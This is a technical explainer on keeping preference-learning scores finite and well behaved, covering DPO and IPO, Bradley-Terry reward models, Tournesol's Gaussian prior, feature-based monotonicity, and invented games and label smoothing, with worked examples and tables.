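Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if raters always prefer A to B, the optimal policy never writes B, no matter how strongly the developer penalises leaving the starting model. The Bradley-Terry gap between A and B is infinite in this case, so e^(gap/β) is infinite for every penalty strength β. The recorded labels can all favour A even when some raters would choose B. If 80% of raters would choose A, three raters will all choose A about half the time.

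The problem comes from using log-odds as the reward. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 91% adds about 2.3 to its log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids the worst of this problem because the reward model is underfitted. When one response always wins, the gap between the two scores should be infinite, but regularisation keeps it finite, so the penalty on the policy can still constrain it.

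Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no separate reward model to underfit. It starts from the formula for π* and solves for the score:

s(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z.

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a gap. Let h be the change in the log-odds of writing A instead of B,

h = ln(π(A)/π(B)) − ln(π₀(A)/π₀(B)).

The gap is then βh, so the Bradley-Terry loss becomes −ln σ(βh), which developers can minimise directly by adjusting the policy. Whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a finite minimum, DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimal policy, even if raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

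On separable data, the loss keeps falling as h grows, so no finite h minimizes it. β still affects how far the policy has moved when training stops. If the implied gap has reached 5, h is 5 when β = 1 and 50 when β = 0.1, so the odds have risen by a factor of e^5 (about 148) in the first case and e^50 in the second. But whatever the value of β, the policy moves toward giving the rejected response a probability of zero.

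### A loss with a finite target

As a remedy, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose rewarding the probability of winning instead of its log-odds. A response's score, w(y), is then its average chance of beating a response drawn from the same source as the data set. Because w(y) lies between 0 and 1, two scores can't differ by more than 1. The researchers call the method identity preference optimisation (IPO) because it leaves the probability untransformed.

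The same formula for the optimal policy applies, with w in place of s. Taking logarithms gives, for every pair,

h = (w(A) − w(B)) / β.

One could fit h to this value by least squares, but nobody observes the win rates directly. The paper shows that a single label can stand in for them. Let I be 1 if the rater chose A and 0 otherwise. Minimising the average of (h − I/β)² leads to the same policy, provided that both responses in each pair come independently from the same source. Each labelled pair then counts twice, once in each order. With h measured from the chosen response to the rejected one, the two terms are (h − 1/β)² and h², and their average is

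(h − 1/(2β))² + a constant.

The target for h is therefore 1/(2β), which is finite. With β = 1, training aims to multiply the odds of the chosen response by 1.65, and with β = 0.1 by 148. Once h passes the target, the same label starts to pull it back. No comparison ever does that under the Bradley-Terry loss. (Published versions of the formula differ. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the loss as (βh − 1/2)², which has the same minimum, while Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, use 1 instead of 1/2, which is equivalent to halving β.)

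If several raters judge the same pair and a share p choose A, the best h is the log-odds of p divided by β under DPO, and (p − 1/2)/β under IPO. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B when β = 1 and the data contain only this pair.

| Share of labels for A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.11 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 1.22 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.49 |
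| 99% | 99 | 1.63 |
| 100% | infinite | 1.65 |

The numbers for moderate majorities also differ, so knowing which β works well for one method doesn't help much in choosing β for the other.

The paper's experiments are very small. In the main one, the policy has three options and the data contain one label per pair: a over b, b over c and a over c. Each policy was trained for 18,000 steps, with ten random seeds per setting. DPO converged to always choosing option a at every β, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform starting policy when β was large. Calculating the minimum of the IPO loss for these data gives a, b and c probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at β = 1, while option a gets 96% at β = 0.1.

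Two further examples are less convincing. The first is meant to show that DPO drives the probability of an option c that never wins to zero. But the printed data set has only two labels, a over b and b over a, so neither loss depends on c. The reported result presumably comes from data in which c lost at least once. The second example has four options and some cyclic preferences. DPO reportedly picks an option that wins 99% of its comparisons with one rival and loses to the other two, while IPO picks the option that beats every rival 75% of the time. But if every pair appears equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank options by total wins, so the minimum of the DPO loss would also favour IPO's choice, which has more wins.

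Later work supports the diagnosis more than it supports IPO as the cure. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports over-optimisation under DPO in every base model it tested. Early stopping is the obvious substitute for the underfitted reward model that DPO lacks, but in that paper, stopping at the lowest held-out loss did not select the best checkpoint. The paper's solution is an ensemble of policies, not IPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO for noisy labels and for training over several epochs, but as practical advice with no experiment to support it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests of IPO on language models to future work.

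IPO is also mathematically attractive because its optimum has an explicit formula. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO's optimum generally does not. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) lists several methods that build on IPO, including one for general preferences.

The explicit formula has a drawback, because win rates depend on the opponents. Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time. If a data source produces only A and B, equally often, their win rates are 70% and 30%, and IPO with β = 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.49. If 90% of the responses are instead ones that always lose to both, the win rates are 97% and 93%, and the factor is only 1.04. The difference between the Bradley-Terry scores of A and B is ln 9 in both cases, given enough comparisons and raters who follow the model.

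DPO and IPO can also both shift probability to responses that no rater has seen. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the ratio between two responses' probabilities, but not how far each one moves. If both probabilities fall by half, h is unchanged, and the lost probability can go to unseen responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three options in which the data never include the third, and infinitely many policies minimise the loss. In reinforcement learning, the divergence penalty applies to whatever the policy writes. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem that DPO and IPO need data covering the responses of every possible policy to guarantee the optimal one, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the optimal policy's responses.

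### The case for order alone

One response to problems caused by the size of the gaps is to require only that the reward model put responses in the right order. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue that this is enough in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper. They call a reward model order-consistent if, for any two responses, the one with the higher true score also gets the higher learned score. The learned scores are then a strictly increasing function of the true ones.

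True scores are not available, so the paper uses agreement with raters' labels. It assumes that raters are right more often when the gap between true scores is larger, and proves that near-perfect agreement with the labels implies a mostly correct order, but the guarantee is loose. If a model agrees with 99.75% of labels, the share of pairs it is guaranteed to order correctly is 75% minus the share on which raters are right less than about 97% of the time. Real raters disagree far too often for a reward model to reach 99.75% agreement on new comparisons.

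Their alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier. Each comparison becomes two training examples, one response labelled "won" and the other labelled "lost", and the classifier learns to predict the label from one response at a time. The score is the predicted log-odds of winning. Developers can use any standard classifier, including decision trees, whereas a Bradley-Terry model has to process both responses with the same network and compare the results.

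With the classifier, adding a constant to all scores changes the loss, so the data determine the offset. Scores can still inflate, though, because a response that appears once and wins has a best-fitting score of plus infinity. The classifier also ignores which opponent each response faced. In the earlier example, X and Y had the same record against opponents of different strength. The Bradley-Terry fit puts X ahead, while a classifier with a free score for each item gives both a score of zero. A classifier can get the order right only if opponents are of similar strength on average, or if shared features of the text compensate for the difference.

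Sun and colleagues prove that the preference probabilities and score gaps from a neural Bradley-Terry model converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate, so they do not reject Bradley-Terry on theoretical grounds. The proof assumes that the true score is a smooth function of a numerical summary of the text (an embedding), that training comes close to the lowest possible loss, that the network's weights are bounded, and that few pairs have probabilities near 0 or 1. The last two assumptions exclude most of what causes score inflation. The error bound for a score gap also contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for an even pair and about 100 when one response is preferred 99% of the time, so lopsided comparisons give little information about the size of the gap.

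Convergence can also be extremely slow. Apart from logarithmic terms, the bound shrinks as n^(−k/(k+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the dimension of the embedding and k grows with the smoothness of the true score. With k = 2 and d = 1,000, doubling the data reduces this factor by 0.14%.

The experiments included over 12,000 runs. They used three open models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with and without fine-tuning, and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Existing reward models served as the raters, with noise added so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. Small networks and decision trees were trained on embeddings of the responses, using 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and each was judged by the true score of the response it picked as the best of 500. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer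 than 10% of the labels were wrong, and their results worsened less as the labels got noisier.

Comparing responses to different prompts also helped, most of all when the two responses to a single prompt were similar in quality. According to the paper, this is because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so raters make fewer mistakes.

Best-of-500 sampling was a practical choice, since 12,000 reinforcement learning runs would have taken far too much compute. But this method uses only the order of the scores, so a classifier whose scores were ten times too large would have produced the same result.

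### Order in reinforcement learning

Razin and colleagues studied what happens when a reward model ranks responses perfectly but the gaps between their scores are small. They measured reward variance, the variance of the scores across responses that the policy is likely to generate. When it is low, the gradient is small for every policy that picks tokens with a softmax function, as language models do. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance. In a simplified setting, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve it quickly, because that model gives a high score to one good response that the policy already generates sometimes.

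For the main experiment, a strong existing reward model supplied the true scores. The team trained five Bradley-Terry models on its labels and made a sixth reward model by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. They normalised all six to the same overall scale and used each to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average of the others for the same prompt. The squeezed model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.11. The Bradley-Terry models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly, with variances of 0.31 to 0.63, but training on them raised the true reward considerably faster than training on the squeezed model. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of them worked better than training on the true scores.

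Across these six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Six models are very few, and the team designed one of them to have high accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation does not establish a general rule. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

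Inflating every score equally would not have helped the squeezed model, because normalisation would have undone the change. Uneven inflation can make things worse. If a reward model gives extreme scores to responses that the policy rarely writes, normalising over the whole data set leaves little variance among the scores of the responses that the policy usually writes.

Large gaps between scores also did not make up for ranking responses in the wrong order. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. One of these models had the highest reward variance for every policy but was the least accurate on a standard benchmark. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own reward, but not the largest increase in the true reward. In the main experiment, the true reward eventually stopped rising with longer training on the Bradley-Terry models, and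 in some cases it fell.

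## A Gaussian prior on scores: the Tournesol platform

Rescaling scores after training cannot undo uneven inflation, and early stopping makes the gaps between scores depend on the training schedule. A prior instead limits the scores during fitting. Before seeing any comparisons, the developer assumes that scores are normally distributed around zero, and then finds the scores that are most probable given this assumption and the data.

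Tournesol, an open-source platform for comparing YouTube videos, uses a Gaussian prior when fitting scores to judgements from thousands of volunteers. A contributor picks two videos and reports which one they would recommend more widely. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as reliability and clarity. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) describe the goal as a large, trustworthy database of human judgements for training recommendation algorithms. The team chose comparisons over ratings partly because it feared that contributors would overuse the ends of a rating scale.

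*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the current scoring system. The paper's September 2024 version reports over 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. Tournesol fits a separate set of scores for each contributor, then rescales these sets and combines them. Each video a contributor has compared gets its own free score, as a chess player does in the classical model, rather than a score computed by a neural network.

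### Comparisons on a slider

Contributors answer with a slider, now in whole steps from −10 to 10, so they can report how much better one video is than the other. Let r be the slider position divided by 10, positive when the contributor favours A over B, and let g be the score gap s(A) − s(B).

The 2021 system used r directly in the Bradley-Terry loss, as ln(1 + e^(−rg)). If the contributor leaves the slider in the middle, r is 0 and the loss is ln 2 whatever the gap g, so the answer has no effect on the scores. Hoang and colleagues pointed this out themselves and called for a better model. With a mild preference such as r = 0.5, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, only more slowly than with r = 1, so even "slightly better" pushes the two scores apart without limit.

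Fageot and colleagues solved both problems with a family of generalised Bradley-Terry models. To build one, the developer chooses a root law, which is the distribution of answers to expect when the two items are equally good. With f(r) for the root law, the probability of answer r at gap g is

p(r) = f(r) × e^(rg) / Z(g),

where Z(g) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a gap of zero this is just the root law. A positive gap makes answers in favour of A more likely and answers in favour of B less likely.

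The root law of the ordinary Bradley-Terry model is a fair coin flip. If a win counts as +1/2 and a loss as −1/2, the probability of a win is e^(g/2) / (e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2)), which is the standard logistic function of g. If they count as +1 and −1, the probability is the logistic function of 2g, which doubles the slope. The 2023 paper's definition also gives this doubled slope, although the paper equates outcomes of ±1 with the standard formula. The win-or-loss examples below use ±1/2, and the slider examples use the range from −1 to 1.

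Tournesol's root law is uniform, so every slider position is equally likely when two videos are equally good. I find this odd, since I would expect most answers to fall near the middle. The family also includes root laws that peak there, such as f(r) = ¾(1 − r²).

For any root law, the average answer at gap g is the derivative of ln Z(g). With the uniform law, this average is coth(g) − 1/g, and the gap that best fits a single answer is the one where the average equals that answer. Slider positions of 1, 5, 8 and 9 correspond to gaps of 0.3, 1.8, 5 and 10. An answer in the middle now pulls the two scores together, and only answers at the ends of the slider are still best fit by an infinite gap.

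The scale is very stretched near the ends, so a contributor's slider habits strongly affect the size of their scores. The 2021 paper shows two people who rated similar videos, one mostly near the middle and the other much nearer the ends. If one person moves the slider to 5 and another to 9 to express the same opinion, the resulting score gaps differ by a factor of more than five. This is one reason Tournesol rescales each contributor's scores before combining them.

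### From a prior to a penalty

The prior gives each score s a probability density proportional to e^(−s²/(2σ²)), where σ² is the variance. (To avoid confusion with the logistic function, the formulas below write that function out as "logistic".) By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of scores given the comparisons is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the most probable scores, the MAP estimate, are those that minimise

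sum over items of s²/(2σ²) + sum over comparisons of (ln Z(g) − rg).

The second sum is the ordinary loss. For a win in the two-outcome model, ln Z(g) − rg equals ln(1 + e^(−g)) minus a constant. The first sum is the penalty. A small variance penalizes large scores heavily, and an infinite variance removes the penalty. Tournesol weights the squared scores by 0.02, which corresponds to a variance of 50.

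Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, offers some justification for the normal distribution, based on four conditions for rating sports teams fairly. The prior must not change when two teams are swapped, or when wins and losses are swapped. It must be a proper probability distribution, and removing a team must not affect the prior for the others. Independent normal distributions with the same variance meet all four conditions, while several earlier proposals fail at least one. But any prior that gives each team the same symmetric distribution, independently of the others, also meets them, including one equivalent to adding invented games. Fairness is therefore not a reason to prefer the normal distribution to these alternatives. Its appeal is mostly mathematical, because it gives a squared penalty, which curves upward equally everywhere.

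### What the prior guarantees

This curvature guarantees exactly one finite solution. The comparison terms are convex, meaning that they never curve downward, and the penalty adds a curvature of 1/σ² in every direction, so the total has a single lowest point. That point is finite even on separable data, because the comparison terms fall at most in proportion to the score gaps, while the penalty grows with the square of the scores.

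At the lowest point all the derivatives are zero, which gives an equation for each item:

s(i) = σ² × (sum of i's observed outcomes − sum of i's expected outcomes).

When each comparison records only a win or a loss, an item's score under the prior is σ² times its actual wins minus the wins the fitted model predicts, with the subtraction done first. An item with a positive score has therefore won more than predicted, and one with a negative score has won less. The plain Bradley-Terry fit, which has no prior, makes actual and predicted wins equal.

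Adding these equations over all items shows that the scores sum to zero, because each comparison appears twice on the right with opposite signs and cancels. The prior therefore fixes the offset. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) imposes a zero sum as a separate constraint, but it already follows from independent zero-mean normal priors. The scores also sum to zero within any group of items that has no comparisons with the rest. If a contributor compares cooking videos only with each other and physics videos only with each other, both groups average zero. The two groups then look equally good on average because of the prior, although the contributor never expressed that view.

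The same equation limits every score. In the win-or-loss model, observed and expected outcomes differ by less than 1 per comparison, so a score can't be further from zero than σ² times the item's number of comparisons. On Tournesol's slider the difference can be almost 2, so with a variance σ² of 50 the limit is 100 per comparison, though actual scores stay far below it.

If a contributor changes one answer to favour item A more strongly over item B, A's score rises. Fageot and colleagues prove this with a result about matrices, but a short informal argument covers small changes. Differentiating the equations shows that the change in any third item's score is a weighted average of the changes in its opponents' scores, shrunk towards zero, so no third item's score can rise the most. B's can't either, because its equation has an extra negative term. The scores still sum to zero, so at least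 one must rise, and the one that rises the most must be A's.

A drawback of graded answers is that a comparison favouring A can lower A's score. The score rises only if the answer is better for A than the model predicted. If A already leads B by 10 on Tournesol's scale, the expected slider position is 9, so a new answer of 5 in A's favour lowers A's score. This can't happen in the win-or-loss model, because a win is always better than the expected result.

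The last guarantee limits the effect of any one comparison, which matters on a website where people often misclick. A comparison enters the equations of only two items, and changing it alters each equation by a limited amount. Because the total curves upward by at least 1/σ² in every direction, such a change can move its lowest point only a limited distance. For answers between −1 and 1, Fageot and colleagues prove that adding, removing or changing one comparison moves the full list of scores a distance of at most 4√2 × σ², or about 5.7σ². A sharper inequality would halve this bound. At Tournesol's variance the bound is 283, which is too loose to offer much protection in practice. If the answers have no upper limit, as with a normal root law, there is no bound, because a contributor could enter an arbitrarily large number.

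### Two items, one of which always wins

Suppose raters compare A with B n times and A always wins. The scores sum to zero, so they are d/2 and −d/2, where d is the gap. The expected number of wins for A is n × logistic(d), so A's surplus is n × logistic(−d), and the equation for its score becomes

d = 2nσ² × logistic(−d).

With a variance of 1, the gap is 0.67 after one win, 2.13 after ten and 3.91 after a hundred. Under the model, A's chances of winning the next comparison are then 66%, 89% and 98%, respectively.

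The variance and the number of wins enter the equation only as a product, so one win with a variance of 10 gives the same gap as ten wins with a variance of 1.

| Wins for A, no losses | Gap, variance 0.1 | Gap, variance 1 | Gap, variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.13 | 3.91 |
| 100 | 2.13 | 3.91 | 5.83 |

For any set of comparisons, repeating every comparison ten times has exactly the same effect as making the variance ten times larger. When one option wins every comparison, the score gap still grows without limit as wins accumulate, but only by about 2 for each tenfold increase in wins. This growth is reasonable because a hundred wins in a row are much better evidence of a lopsided preference than one win.

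When raters disagree, the prior has less effect. If A wins 7 of 10 comparisons, the plain fit gives a gap of 0.85, and a prior with a variance of 1 reduces it to 0.69. If A wins 70 of 100, the same prior reduces the gap only to 0.83.

### Items with few comparisons

Shrinkage is strongest for items with few comparisons, and this can change the ranking. Suppose X has won its only comparison and Y has won 9 of 10, all against opponents whose scores are firmly established at zero.

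| Prior variance | Score of X (1 win in 1) | Score of Y (9 wins in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 2.17 |
| No prior | infinite | 2.20 |

Y ranks first with a variance of 1 or 10, but X ranks first with a variance of 100. So besides keeping the scores finite, the variance determines how much evidence an item needs before it can overtake one with a longer record.

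An item with no comparisons gets a score of exactly zero. Without an adjustment, an average rated video on Tournesol would also score zero, the same as a random unrated video, even though contributors mostly rate videos they consider good. The system therefore shifts the scores so that about 15% of rated videos fall below zero, which is the share the team assumes are worse than a random video.

Tournesol also records how precisely the answers determine each score. It moves the score up and down from its fitted value until the likelihood, calculated without the prior, has fallen by a factor of e. If a contributor preferred a video by the full length of the slider in every comparison, raising its score never lowers the likelihood, so its upper uncertainty is infinite. When the system later combines contributors, this person's score can raise the video's public score but cannot lower it. I think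 this treatment is sensible for a score that is finite only because of the prior, and a reward model that reports a single number doesn't show which scores are of this kind.

### How Tournesol chose its variance

Hoang and colleagues compare three weights for the penalty in *Solidago*. The weight's effect is easiest to see for a contributor who has compared only two videos. The table gives the gap between the two videos' scores after one answer, calculated with Tournesol's uniform root law.

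| Penalty weight | Variance | Gap after an answer of 5 | Gap after an answer of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.24 | 3.1 |
| 0.02 (chosen) | 50 | 1.71 | 10 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 1.79 | 31.6 |

A moderate answer gives almost the same gap at the two weaker settings, since its best gap is finite even without a prior. The gap from an extreme answer depends almost entirely on the prior. This fits what the team saw in its own data. With a weight of 0.2, only videos with many comparisons could reach very high or very low scores. With 0.002, the team worried that a single comparison could give a video an extreme score.

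The team chose between these settings by looking at how the scores spread out, and reports no test of which one best predicts new answers. Fageot and colleagues measured accuracy on simulated data, using 500 items whose true scores had a variance of 1 and giving each pair a 20% chance of being compared. A weak penalty gave a slightly smaller error than no penalty, and they conjecture that the best prior variance equals the variance of the true scores. But each simulated item had about 100 comparisons, so the prior had little effect. Tournesol contributors have made an average of only 19 comparisons each, across all items.

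A normal prior also doesn't make the fitted scores normally distributed. After Tournesol rescales its contributors to a common scale, many scores are more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. The system then divides the scores by a measure of spread chosen to cover about 90% of them, and squeezes the results into a range from −100 to 100.

### When scores come from features

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, and the model described so far would give them all zero. Scoring them better requires information about the items. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest way to use such information. Each item has a list of numerical features, its score is a weighted sum of them, and the Gaussian prior applies to the weights. This is equivalent to a Gaussian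 prior on the scores, with correlations between items whose features overlap.

Scores are no longer guaranteed to rise with wins, even with two features and one comparison. In the paper's example, A has features (1, 0), B has (2, 0) and C has (0, 1), and a rater prefers A to B. A can score above B only if the first weight is negative. With a prior variance of 1 and the two-outcome model, that weight becomes −0.40, so A scores −0.40, B scores −0.80 and C stays at zero. A won its only comparison, but that win lowered its score below that of C, which was never compared with anything. If the first feature is length in pages, the model now penalizes length, which lowers the scores of both A and B. The scores also no longer sum to zero.

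Neural networks have the same weakness. Let ∇s(A) be the gradient of A's score with respect to the network's weights. A small step of gradient descent on a win for A over B changes A's score in proportion to

|∇s(A)|² − ∇s(A)·∇s(B).

A's score falls if B's gradient points in a similar direction to A's and is longer. The gap between A and B never shrinks, since it changes in proportion to |∇s(A) − ∇s(B)|². Training can therefore reduce the loss while lowering the score of the preferred response. The 2025 paper connects this to the finding that preference training of language models can make the preferred response less likely, and argues that most deployed methods lack the guarantee. A rater who saw a favourite's score drop after voting for it might reasonably start voting tactically.

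A squared-score penalty still limits the scores a network gives to responses in its training data. If every score is zero, the penalty is zero and the loss is ln 2 per comparison. If each response appears in one comparison, any fit at least as good as this one has an average squared score of at most 0.69σ². The penalty does not limit the score of a new response.

### Conditions that restore the guarantee

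For two items in the linear model, the exact condition is that the overlap between their feature lists (the sum of the products of matching features) must not exceed either item's overlap with itself. The example above violates this condition because A's overlap with B is 2 and A's overlap with itself is 1. Scaling all feature lists to the same geometric length would satisfy the condition.

With more items it is not enough, because other comparisons interfere. The paper gives an example with five items, which can be read as videos. Videos 1, 2 and 3 share a channel, and videos 3, 4 and 5 share a topic. A video's score is the sum of a channel score and a topic score, and all five feature lists have the same length. Suppose video 2 has already been compared with each of the others, and video 1 with video 5. Another answer preferring video 2 to video 3 can then lower video 2's score. The answer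 lowers the topic score that videos 3, 4 and 5 share, which would widen video 2's lead over videos 4 and 5. That conflicts with the earlier comparisons, so the model compensates partly by lowering the score of video 2's channel.

Using only channels or only topics would have been safe, because Fageot and colleagues prove that scores rise with wins whenever each item belongs to exactly one category and its score is the sum of a category score and an individual term of any size. Suppose A and C are on one channel, B is on another, and A wins a single comparison with B. If the channel scores and individual terms each have a prior variance of 1, A scores 0.52, B scores −0.52, and C scores 0.26 despite having no comparisons.

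The general condition concerns the matrix of overlaps between all items. The paper calls the features a diffusion embedding if, for every positive constant added to the diagonal, the inverse of the resulting matrix has no positive entries off the diagonal and each of its rows has a positive sum. It proves that the guarantee holds for such features. The name comes from an analogy with heat, in which items are like rooms. Earlier comparisons and shared features let heat flow between the rooms, and the prior lets some of it leak away. A vote for A over B pumps heat from B into A, and A warms up more than any other room. Features that violate the condition can act like a connection that cools one room when its neighbour gets warmer, and then A may not warm up.

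Few natural features meet the condition for the guarantee. With one feature and no individual term, the guarantee holds only if all the feature's positive values are equal and all its negative values are equal. Word count, for example, fails this condition as soon as two responses differ in length. Adding an individual term for each item helps, and a large enough term always restores the guarantee for a given set of comparisons. The size needed depends on the comparisons, and the model generalises less as the term grows. A developer can also add a penalty on squared differences between the scores of similar items, which never breaks the guarantee when the features form a diffusion embedding.

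The experiments in the 2025 paper all use simulated data. In the first, the researchers drew random features for 2 to 15 items and checked whether the guarantee held. The guarantee usually failed when there were many more items than features, and adding an individual term for each item made it hold much more often.

The other two experiments measured accuracy. With 25 items and 500 comparisons, a model with both individual terms and features had a lower error than a model with only one of the two. The model with only individual terms did well when there were few features, and the model with only features did well when there were many. In the last experiment, with 20 items in up to 10 categories, giving the model the categories greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed to reach a given error.

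These gains are unsurprising, since the researchers generated the true scores from the same kind of model that then did best. With the random features in the 25-item experiment, scores are not guaranteed in general to rise with wins, so the results there do not show how much requiring that guarantee would reduce accuracy. The proofs cover only linear models. No comparable condition is known for a reward model built on a language model, and the gradient formula above gives little reason to expect the guarantee to hold by chance.

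## Invented games and smoothed labels

Developers can also keep scores finite by adding invented comparisons to the data. If A has beaten B ten times out of ten, adding half a win for each side gives the gap between their scores a finite best value. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) works out how two such schemes affect Bradley-Terry scores. Statisticians have long used a similar correction for tables of counts, adding a small constant to every cell to avoid infinite odds. Label smoothing, which treats a recorded pick as 95% certain instead of 100%, also amounts to inventing comparisons, but the amount of invented data grows with the amount of real data.

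### Invented games between every pair

In Glickman's pseudo-game scheme, every item gets δ extra wins and δ extra losses against every other item, where δ can be a fraction. Suppose there are only two items and A has won all n comparisons with B. A's record becomes n + δ wins and δ losses, so the fitted gap is

g = ln((n + δ)/δ).

With ten wins and δ = 1/2, this is ln 21, or 3.04.

One way to choose δ is to decide how much a single win should count. After A wins once, the model gives it a chance of (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ) of winning again. That is 75% with δ = 1/2, 95% with δ = 1/18 and 99% with δ = 1/98.

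The invented games penalize the score gap g. One invented win and one invented loss add −ln σ(g) − ln σ(−g) to the training loss, where σ is the logistic function. Near zero this is about g²/4 plus a constant, so each pair contributes about δg²/4, ignoring the constant. Over all pairs of J items, the squared gaps add up to J times the sum of squared scores, minus the square of the sum of the scores. If the scores are small and sum to zero, the total penalty is about δJ/4 times the sum of squared scores, which is the same as a Gaussian prior.

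The developer has to constrain the scores to sum to zero separately, because invented games between items don't fix the offset. These games depend only on the gaps between scores, which stay the same when 5 is added to every score.

### A phantom opponent

Glickman's other scheme adds a single phantom player whose score is fixed at zero. Every real item gets ρ wins and ρ losses against it, which adds

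ρ × [ln(1 + e^s) + ln(1 + e^(−s))]

to the loss for an item with score s. Near zero this is a constant plus ρs²/4. Since the penalty applies to each score and not to gaps, it also fixes the offset. Adding up the equations for all items cancels the real comparisons and leaves the condition that the items' average chance of beating the phantom is exactly one half.

The phantom's penalty is much weaker than a squared penalty for scores far from zero. A squared penalty pulls on a score in proportion to its size, but the phantom's pull never exceeds ρ, so its penalty grows only linearly. With ρ = 1, raising a score from 0 to 10 increases the phantom's penalty by 8.6 and the squared penalty s²/4 by 25.

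The phantom opponent is older than Glickman's paper. Whelan reports that a 1993 rating system for American college hockey gave each team half a win and half a loss against one.

### A season of baseball

Glickman compared both schemes with a squared-score (ridge) penalty on the 2025 Major League Baseball season, which had 30 teams and 2,430 games. These data give finite scores even without a penalty. Ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to nine tenths of the games and checks its predictions on the rest, set the strength of each penalty, selecting δ = 1.26 and ρ = 40. In addition to its 162 real games, each team therefore had about 73 invented games against the other teams in the δ fit and 80 against the phantom in the ρ fit.

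| Penalty | Milwaukee | Toronto | Philadelphia | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.347 | 0.344 | −0.979 |
| Squared scores | 0.240 | 0.207 | 0.219 | −0.580 |
| Pseudo-games | 0.263 | 0.228 | 0.239 | −0.643 |
| Phantom player | 0.258 | 0.223 | 0.234 | −0.629 |

The shrinkage can be roughly predicted by counting games. When teams are close in strength, a game against the phantom counts about as much as a real one, so adding 80 invented games to 162 real ones should shrink a score to 162/242, or 67%, of its original size. Milwaukee's score shrank to 67%, and its predicted chance of beating Colorado fell from 80% to 71%. The squared penalty shrank the scores a little more, mostly because cross-validation chose a stronger setting for it.

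The three penalties are nearly interchangeable here, but all the scores are small. Even at Colorado's unpenalised score, the phantom's penalty is only about 4% lower than the matching squared penalty. The comparison doesn't test the much larger gaps that reward models can produce.

### Smoothing a label invents losses in proportion

Label smoothing gives the recorded pick a target probability of 1 − ε and the other option ε. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show that the loss for one comparison becomes

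L = −ln σ(g) + εg.

This is also the average loss when a fraction ε of real picks go against the winner. Smoothing by 5% therefore has the same effect as one contrary pick in twenty. The loss is lowest when the odds are 19 to 1, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 19, or about 2.94.

Smoothing n straight wins by 5% is equivalent to adding n/18 invented wins and n/18 invented losses, then scaling all the counts down so that they total n again. This adds about half a win and half a loss to ten wins, but about 56 of each to a thousand wins. The table compares this with penalties of fixed strength when A and B are the only items. The Gaussian prior has the same curvature at zero as the phantom's penalty.

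| Wins for A, no losses | Pseudo-games, δ = 1/2 | Phantom player, ρ = 1/2 | Gaussian prior, variance 4 | Labels smoothed to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 3.04 | 3.34 | 3.18 | 2.94 |
| 100 | 5.30 | 5.43 | 5.06 | 2.94 |
| 1,000 | 7.60 | 7.64 | 7.04 | 2.94 |

The effect of a fixed number of invented games shrinks as real comparisons accumulate, but the effect of label smoothing does not. The same is true when raters disagree. If A wins 70% of its comparisons, the score gap is 0.85 without either adjustment. With δ = 1/2, the gap is 0.76 after 10 comparisons and 0.84 after 100. With 5% smoothing, it is 0.75 for any number of comparisons.

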